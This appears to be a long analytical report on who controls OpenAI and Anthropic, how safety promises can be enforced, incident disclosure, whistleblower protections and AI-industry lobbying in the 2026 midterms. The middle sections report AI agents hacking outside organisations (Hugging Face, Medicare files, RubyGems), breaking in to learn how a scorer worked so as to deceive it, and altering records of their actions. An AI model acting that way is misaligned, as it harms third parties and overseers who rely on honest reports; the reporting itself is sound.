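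Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025, a judge refused to block the reorganisation while the case continued. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, which left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The attorney general had more effect than Musk did. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final agreement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants.

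The committee has unusually explicit power to stop a release, but OpenAI's normal procedure leaves the decision to Altman or someone he designates. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill doubts that they can ignore its potential profits. Partial exceptions include the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the business's board without a vote.

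The agreement might also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so the agreement has not yet been tested in this way.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and chose a different structure. They created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to choose a growing share of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus of 26 October, combines this trust with a new company that the seven founders own, called Founder LLC. The filing divides power among five classes of shares:

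| Holder | Voting power | Financial stake from these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven | None |
| Founder LLC (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other directors | None |
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share in general votes | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders (Class E) | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
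| Strategic partners (mostly Class N) | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' 50.1% share came late in the process. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds that the first left control with the trust and gave the founders no such share. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the share lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and if they can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

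This arrangement prevents outside investors from taking over the company or forcing it to put profit first, but the founders still have a financial interest in its success. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each founder, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive for profit. They may still want Anthropic to win for other reasons, such as believing that the technology is safer in their hands.

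*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It can't directly fire the chief executive or stop a model's release. It would have to persuade the directors it chose, or replace them with people who would act. That could take too long if the company planned to release a dangerous model within days. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on such decisions. OpenAI's structure is stronger on this point, at least on paper.

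Anthropic's trust has a majority on the board only if it fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company before its listing, notes that one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could usually break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing someone, but it had not done so for at least five months.

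It has also been hard to establish who can overrule the trust. Under the 2023 design, a supermajority of stockholders could do so, and the required supermajority would grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so nobody could tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust's agreement, which was still unpublished.

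In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the public filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. This makes the trust safer from outside investors and from founders acting alone, but it gives employees a formal role, and OpenAI's employees helped defeat that company's board in 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and they could refuse to help the founders weaken the trust. But they would face that choice when the trustees wanted something expensive, such as a long pause, that could also reduce the value of the employees' shares.

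The trustees may not want such a confrontation. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement a gamble on the trustees' character. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither comes from AI safety research.

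### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt the company. Anthropic's warnings are therefore useful evidence of how it expects safety and profit to conflict, though companies also write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports a warning that Anthropic's public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this harms shareholders in the near term. Investors who buy the shares anyway will find it harder to complain if Anthropic later gives up revenue for safety.

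Anthropic's IPO filing describes using AI to develop AI as both a danger to safety and necessary to the business. The company says that its models already write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that new models could arrive so quickly that the company might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them. Yet according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI.

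Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded less conditional. In a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe and under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this goes further than the pledge Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. But the message includes no test for when a pause is due, and Anthropic alone would decide how much confidence is enough.

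Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, counting all employee options. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's roughly $900 billion in purchase and lease commitments is due within a year.

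Amodei said the money would strengthen Anthropic's resolve to do the right thing, and in the short run its finances support that claim. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion from the share sale. Together, these would cover the next year's commitments three times over, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic made its later commitments on the assumption that revenue will keep growing. The trust and the founders can outvote shareholders, but their votes can't remove the pressure to earn enough to pay suppliers.

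### What makes a promise enforceable

Outsiders can enforce a company's promise only if they can find out when it is broken, have the right to act, and can impose a penalty that matters. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, falls well short of this. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. An auditor might discover a broken promise, and President Trump has since named an official, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force.

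Public benefit status has more legal force but mainly protects shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's purpose, and they normally need to hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring, since 2% of the company would cost tens of billions of dollars. Courts would still defer to any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could have made. People harmed by AI who own no shares have to rely on other laws. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions one such lawsuit, in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

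California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that secretly ignored its own policy could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company can still change the policy if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law therefore makes breaking a promise riskier than openly withdrawing it, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

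The European Union's AI Act sets duties that developers can't change. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

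Basing the fine on the previous year's revenue makes it much weaker for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about $138 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it could avoid a fine only by delaying a model for a month, and the delay cost 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $280 million at the third-quarter rate, twice the maximum fine. In 2027, the maximum will rise to at least $1 billion. The delay would then cost less than the fine, if the company were sure the Commission would impose it.

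The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A withdrawal would cost the developer far more than a fine, because the developer would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted. The Commission might hesitate to use this power once European companies had built the model into their own products, so the threat is most credible before a release.

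## What companies know and outsiders are not told

The European Commission, courts, customers and auditors can punish a developer only for what they find out about, and the developer holds most of the evidence. It keeps the records of what its models did, can read their reasoning, and runs models that nobody outside the company has used. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may notice the break-in but be unable to tell whose agent it was.

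A company can hold evidence it hasn't read. OpenAI's search for past misbehaviour by its agents covered about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A silent company may be hiding a danger or may have missed it, and outsiders often can't tell which. The remedies differ, because a duty to report does little when a company doesn't know it has anything to report.

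### What a developer loses by speaking

When a company admits to a serious incident, customers may leave and investors may decide it is worth less. The admission can become evidence in a lawsuit or criminal investigation. A detailed account may also show competitors how the company trains its models, or prompt a regulator to impose delays that cause the company to lose its lead. The potential losses were unusually large in the summer of 2026. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed paperwork for share sales in June. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI later sought, a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $12.5 billion.

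Silence is also risky, because the company will look worse if someone else exposes the incident. Suppose that disclosing it now would cost the company L, that exposure after a cover-up would cost a larger amount M, and that the chance of exposure is q. Silence is then cheaper on average if:

qM < L, or equivalently q < L/M

If exposure would cost three times as much as a confession, a company that cared only about money would keep quiet whenever it put the chance of exposure below one in three. Outsiders can make silence less attractive by getting better at finding incidents, punishing concealment more heavily, or treating companies that report early more leniently.

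### Whom a secret protects

Developers can sometimes protect the public by sharing information only with those who can reduce a danger. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI (2026) reported the flaw privately so that the company could fix it. Publishing the details before the fix would have helped criminals attack the software's users.

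Secrecy looks more self-serving when it also excludes victims and regulators, or when it covers facts that no attacker could use, such as the date a manager learned of a problem. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack. They could explain how the agents had behaved, but Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted appropriately given what it knew and when it knew it.

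Other omissions are harder to classify. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Publishing them might help someone repeat the attack, but it would also show how far OpenAI's wording had encouraged the attack. OpenAI could instead show the instructions to a regulator in confidence.

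### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as KQED reports, and made it public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had also reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI still didn't know that it was responsible. According to Forlini, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found evidence that the agents were its own. It said so publicly the next day.

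OpenAI was quick to admit responsibility once it knew about the attack, but it took a week to find out. It had also missed earlier chances to prevent it. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI had noticed that models under test were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The outside investigators agreed not to ask how seriously the team took this warning or whom it told.

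OpenAI's first account was also wrong about why the agents had attacked. On 21 July, it wrote that all the evidence suggested they were looking for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood later studied about 1,300 agent transcripts and concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. An agent that breaks in to hide its cheating is more worrying than one that only wants the answers. OpenAI had labelled its findings preliminary, and it supplied the transcripts that corrected them, so the error is not evidence of dishonesty. But for five weeks, the public had only the account of the company with the most at stake. When journalists questioned OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in late July, he avoided answering because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune (2026).

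### The Medicare files

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was answering a question about medical spending in an internal test. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

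Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament to trace how officials learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government caused some of that nine-day delay, but OpenAI could have avoided much of it by telephoning a senior official.

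OpenAI failed to detect the breach for up to eight weeks, then knew about it for at least four more without telling the victim. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a good reason to postpone a public announcement, but a weak one for not warning the agency, whose server had a flaw that someone with worse intentions might also have found. On 1 September, during those four weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and the breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Either Altman knew about the breach and withheld it from a government that his company's agent had hacked, or nobody had told him almost three weeks after his security team recorded it.

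Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

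OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day but took at least four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The formula above would predict this difference. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in the police, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping its part secret. Services Australia had noticed nothing, and Kwon agreed that it might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. But the Hugging Face attack was also much more serious, and the Medicare breach was one of many cases OpenAI was checking at the time. OpenAI eventually reported a breach it could probably have concealed, which is hard to explain if the company cared only about avoiding embarrassment.

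### Incidents that outsiders found first

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's own search, which it said was costing more than $500,000 a day. But outsiders also found incidents that the company had missed or not made public.

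Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) describes several incidents that outside researchers traced to OpenAI's agents. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, linked the agents to an attack on the software distribution service RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees hadn't realised until then that their AI was responsible. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers said the activity went beyond what its report had described.

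On 23 September, the research group Transluce published evidence of further attacks, including on a university library in New Mexico and more Australian government websites. It found strong evidence that such activity had begun by March and weaker evidence that it began in November 2025. It found signs that the activity continued until at least 16 September, almost a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) leaves open whether OpenAI was not fully transparent or did not know how far the problem extended. The RubyGems case supports the second explanation, at least for that incident.

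Independent searches of this kind raise the chance of exposure without requiring the developer's cooperation. They rely on traces that agents leave outside the company, so they would not reveal a model that misbehaved entirely within its developer's systems. Transluce's later work as an OpenAI evaluator may not fill this gap, since the organization cannot publish results about internal-only models like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

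### Disclosures by other developers

Anthropic's researchers initially took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their testing environments, but Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. That account suggests carelessness more than a model defeating its controls.

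Judged by the same standards, Anthropic's record is similar in kind to OpenAI's. It too failed to notice the break-ins when they happened, and the public learned of the earliest more than three months later. Its first account was also incomplete, since it disclosed another break-in in September. Anthropic announced the cases itself, which counts in its favour, but it did so when every developer could expect questions about its agents, so it is hard to know whether it would have been as open at another time. In October, its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites, but the value of that assurance depends on how thoroughly Anthropic had looked.

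Meta and Google are harder to judge by the same standards. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, which explained to customers why a product was late but wouldn't help a possible victim check its own systems. Both companies also contributed to METR's risk report, but each controlled which of its non-public evidence appeared there, so readers can't tell a company that had few incidents from one that kept its incidents out of the report.

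### What employees can say

Employees may know of a danger before any evaluator does, and they sometimes know whether the company is hiding it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company. Such an agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids criticism based on public facts as well as the disclosure of secrets. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed.

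The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never used that power, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, putting at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. These terms were less coercive because Anthropic had not tied them to shares people had already earned.

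In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI involve no illegal conduct. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to tolerate open criticism, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after those channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed and might reveal something dangerous by mistake.

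Shares can discourage employees from speaking out even without such an agreement. AI companies typically pay much of an employee's salary in shares that vest (become the employee's property) over several years, so someone who resigns in protest gives up any shares that have not yet vested. Someone who stays and reveals a serious problem may make their own and their colleagues' shares less valuable. A private company can also largely control when employees sell their shares. Anthropic's listing will weaken that control, but it has also made many employees' shares worth far more.

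Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he feared that it and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Giving up that money is evidence that he meant what he said. But his warning was a judgment about the whole industry's direction, and outsiders could not check it as they could have checked a report of a particular failed test.

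Other Anthropic employees spoke out in the same week without resigning. Evan Hubinger, one of its leading scientists, put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, who works on safety, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Employees of many companies would hesitate to say such things in public, so Anthropic deserves some credit for tolerating them. But companies can tolerate opinions more easily than disclosures of test results, incidents and release plans, which outsiders would need to judge whether the fear was justified. Confidentiality agreements normally cover that information. A junior employee whose shares have not vested, or whose visa depends on the job, has much more to lose by speaking out than a well-known scientist. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October may have made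 employees more cautious.

### Incident-reporting laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the law as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries give the state some information about systems that no outsider can examine, but the developers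 write them.

The Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the attack on Hugging Face met the law's definition of an incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents altered the records of what they had done, which looks like deception, and they did it during an evaluation. But OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure their hacking ability, not to see whether they would deceive it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. Anyone arguing that the attack fell into the fourth category would also have to show that the deception materially increased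 the risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they leave the same uncertainty. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state had not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because an agency that received thousands of trivial reports could miss an important one. But if a law leaves doubt about whether an attack by hundreds of agents on another company must be reported, its threshold is too high to give much early warning.

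If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the law doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had once opposed the law. The proposed monitoring would help developers detect more of these attempts, but it would not by itself shorten the delay in telling victims. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security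 incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. California's broader recommendations, published on 18 November, include continuing oversight of developers and state emergency powers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists enhanced whistleblower protections among its main provisions. A developer may not punish employees for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers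 must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who comes across a problem by chance has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. The law that created these protections defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who wanted to warn Australia about the Medicare breach in August would probably not have qualified for them.

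SB 53's whistleblower protections also do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. The law might therefore not have helped the two employees who believed OpenAI had fired them over their contact with evaluators, even if they were right. This gap will matter more as developers rely more on embedded evaluators, because employees are often the only people who can tell an evaluator where to look.

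No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report serious security flaws or dangers, whether to the government or within their company, even if the company had broken no law. Employers could not make people sign those rights away. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

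Until then, the strongest federal protection comes from laws written for investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and it has applied to Anthropic since November. An Anthropic employee who believed the company had misled its shareholders about a dangerous model would have clearer federal protection than one who believed it had misled only the public.

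## How companies influence the rules that govern them

AI companies have more at stake in an incident-reporting or whistleblower law than any individual voter does, and economists who study politics expect this imbalance to favour the companies. One sentence in a bill can cost a developer millions of dollars, so the developer will pay people to follow the bill through each committee, while few voters will ever read it. In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies would use this advantage to obtain rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep new competitors out.

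*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture more broadly, as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A weak law, or no law at all, can be capture if companies brought it about. A good law that a company lobbied for is not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators wrote without industry's influence.

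The lead researcher conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists in AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews record how informed observers saw the industry. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One thought developers had no reason to seek such protection yet because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. Anthropic's revenue shows that this reason no longer holds.

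*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questions Stigler's prediction, arguing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry.

### The channels of influence

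Lobbying is the most visible channel, and interviewees called this kind of direct advocacy important in 13 of the 17 interviews. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. In the same year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI were with industry. Much of this contact is informal, at dinners and private meetings, and an official who refuses to meet a lobbyist can seem rude. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations make this easier, because a company can praise a bill while an association it belongs to opposes it.

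Companies also supply expertise. Officials who know they don't understand a technology ask those who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that these are mostly dominant companies with an interest in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating military strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Companies can choose which facts to provide. Interviewees complained, for instance, that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

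Some companies have helped pay for technical staff in government. The former staffer thought offices with more technical knowledge were sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This might mean the experts had absorbed the industry's views, or that the extreme proposals were badly designed. Whether this fits Wei and colleagues' definition depends on which explanation is true, and the funding alone isn't enough to tell.

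Hiring former officials gives a company their contacts and their knowledge of how a law was written. It may also influence officials still in government who hope to work in the industry later. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of technology companies. He co-founded the French AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. The interviewees disagreed about how much such hiring mattered in early 2024. One expected it to grow once AI laws existed, because the people who wrote the first rules would be in great demand.

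Companies can influence policy indirectly by funding the researchers whom policymakers consult. This influence on academics and think tanks came up in 10 interviews. A funder can shape the debate without dictating conclusions. If it pays for work on how to test models and nobody pays for work on whether to build them, legislators will hear much more about testing. The funding can also discourage criticism from researchers who hope to renew it. But some research on real dangers might not be done without this money, as with the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

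The interviewees' most common concern, raised in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers regard as the problem and which solutions they consider. Companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or that they had to choose between safety and innovation. Some companies also wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models, which would move legal duties from the developer to the hospital or bank that uses its model.

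A company can also set the agenda by acting first. Several interviewees thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the companies' promises to the White House would become the starting point for regulation. They were largely right about California, where SB 53 requires safety frameworks of the kind that companies had already begun to write. Such a law is probably better than none, but legislators who start from current practice may not ask whether a company should be able to rewrite its own framework.

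More recent research has found similar methods in use around the world. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news articles about major AI events for signs of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that they identified 27 patterns and that the techniques resemble those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence that companies use these techniques, but they can rarely show how a law would have differed without them.

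### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In early 2024, only four interviewees thought campaign donations were an important channel of influence for AI companies, and a fifth expected them to become one. By the midterm elections of November 2026, the AI industry was among the largest single-issue spenders. Most of its money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. The model was the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which in 2024 spent heavily against candidates who wanted stricter rules and in favour of possible allies in both parties.

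Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other investors. It wants light national regulation that would override state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, has backing from Anthropic and favours stronger safeguards. The two groups' positions are closer than their advertisements suggest. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some guardrails, especially for children, and they disagree most over whether federal rules should replace state rules.

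Published totals for this spending differ because they measure different things. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, counts donations, whether or not the recipients have spent them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records to add up what the two networks spent on primaries. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White that covers House and Senate seats. A syndicated report in NDTV Profit gives a total for each network, using Public First's own figures for its side.

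| Whose count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign Legal Center | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors, by late September | Over $180 million |
| Sledge | Both networks' spending on primaries | $50.7 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, cited by Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending | At least $54 million |
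| Public First, cited by NDTV Profit | Its own spending | Over $63 million |

These totals exclude most of Elon Musk's political spending. According to NDTV Profit, he put more than $445 million into the election, far more than both AI networks combined. Musk has many political interests besides AI, but officials who benefited from his money may still think of it when they regulate xAI.

### Why win rates mislead

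Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First supported won. Leading the Future gave a lot of its money to candidates who were going to win anyway, so its higher win rate is not good evidence that it spent its money better.

Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 victories even if its money has no effect. If the money raised the eight close candidates' chances to 60%, it would add less than one victory on average, which nobody could detect from the total. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how the same candidates would have done without the money.

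A donor who wants friends in Congress has good reason to support safe candidates. Some seats that are safe in November also have competitive primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes three primaries, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, as races that outside money could decide. But Donald Trump had already endorsed two of the super PAC's three candidates, so a primary victory wouldn't prove much about the effect of its money either. One of them, Aaron Flint in Montana, later lost the general election in a district that Fox had called reliably Republican.

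The networks mostly avoided close races in November. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race. Stan reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans did badly across the country that year, so her loss doesn't show that the money was useless.

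### The campaign against Alex Bores

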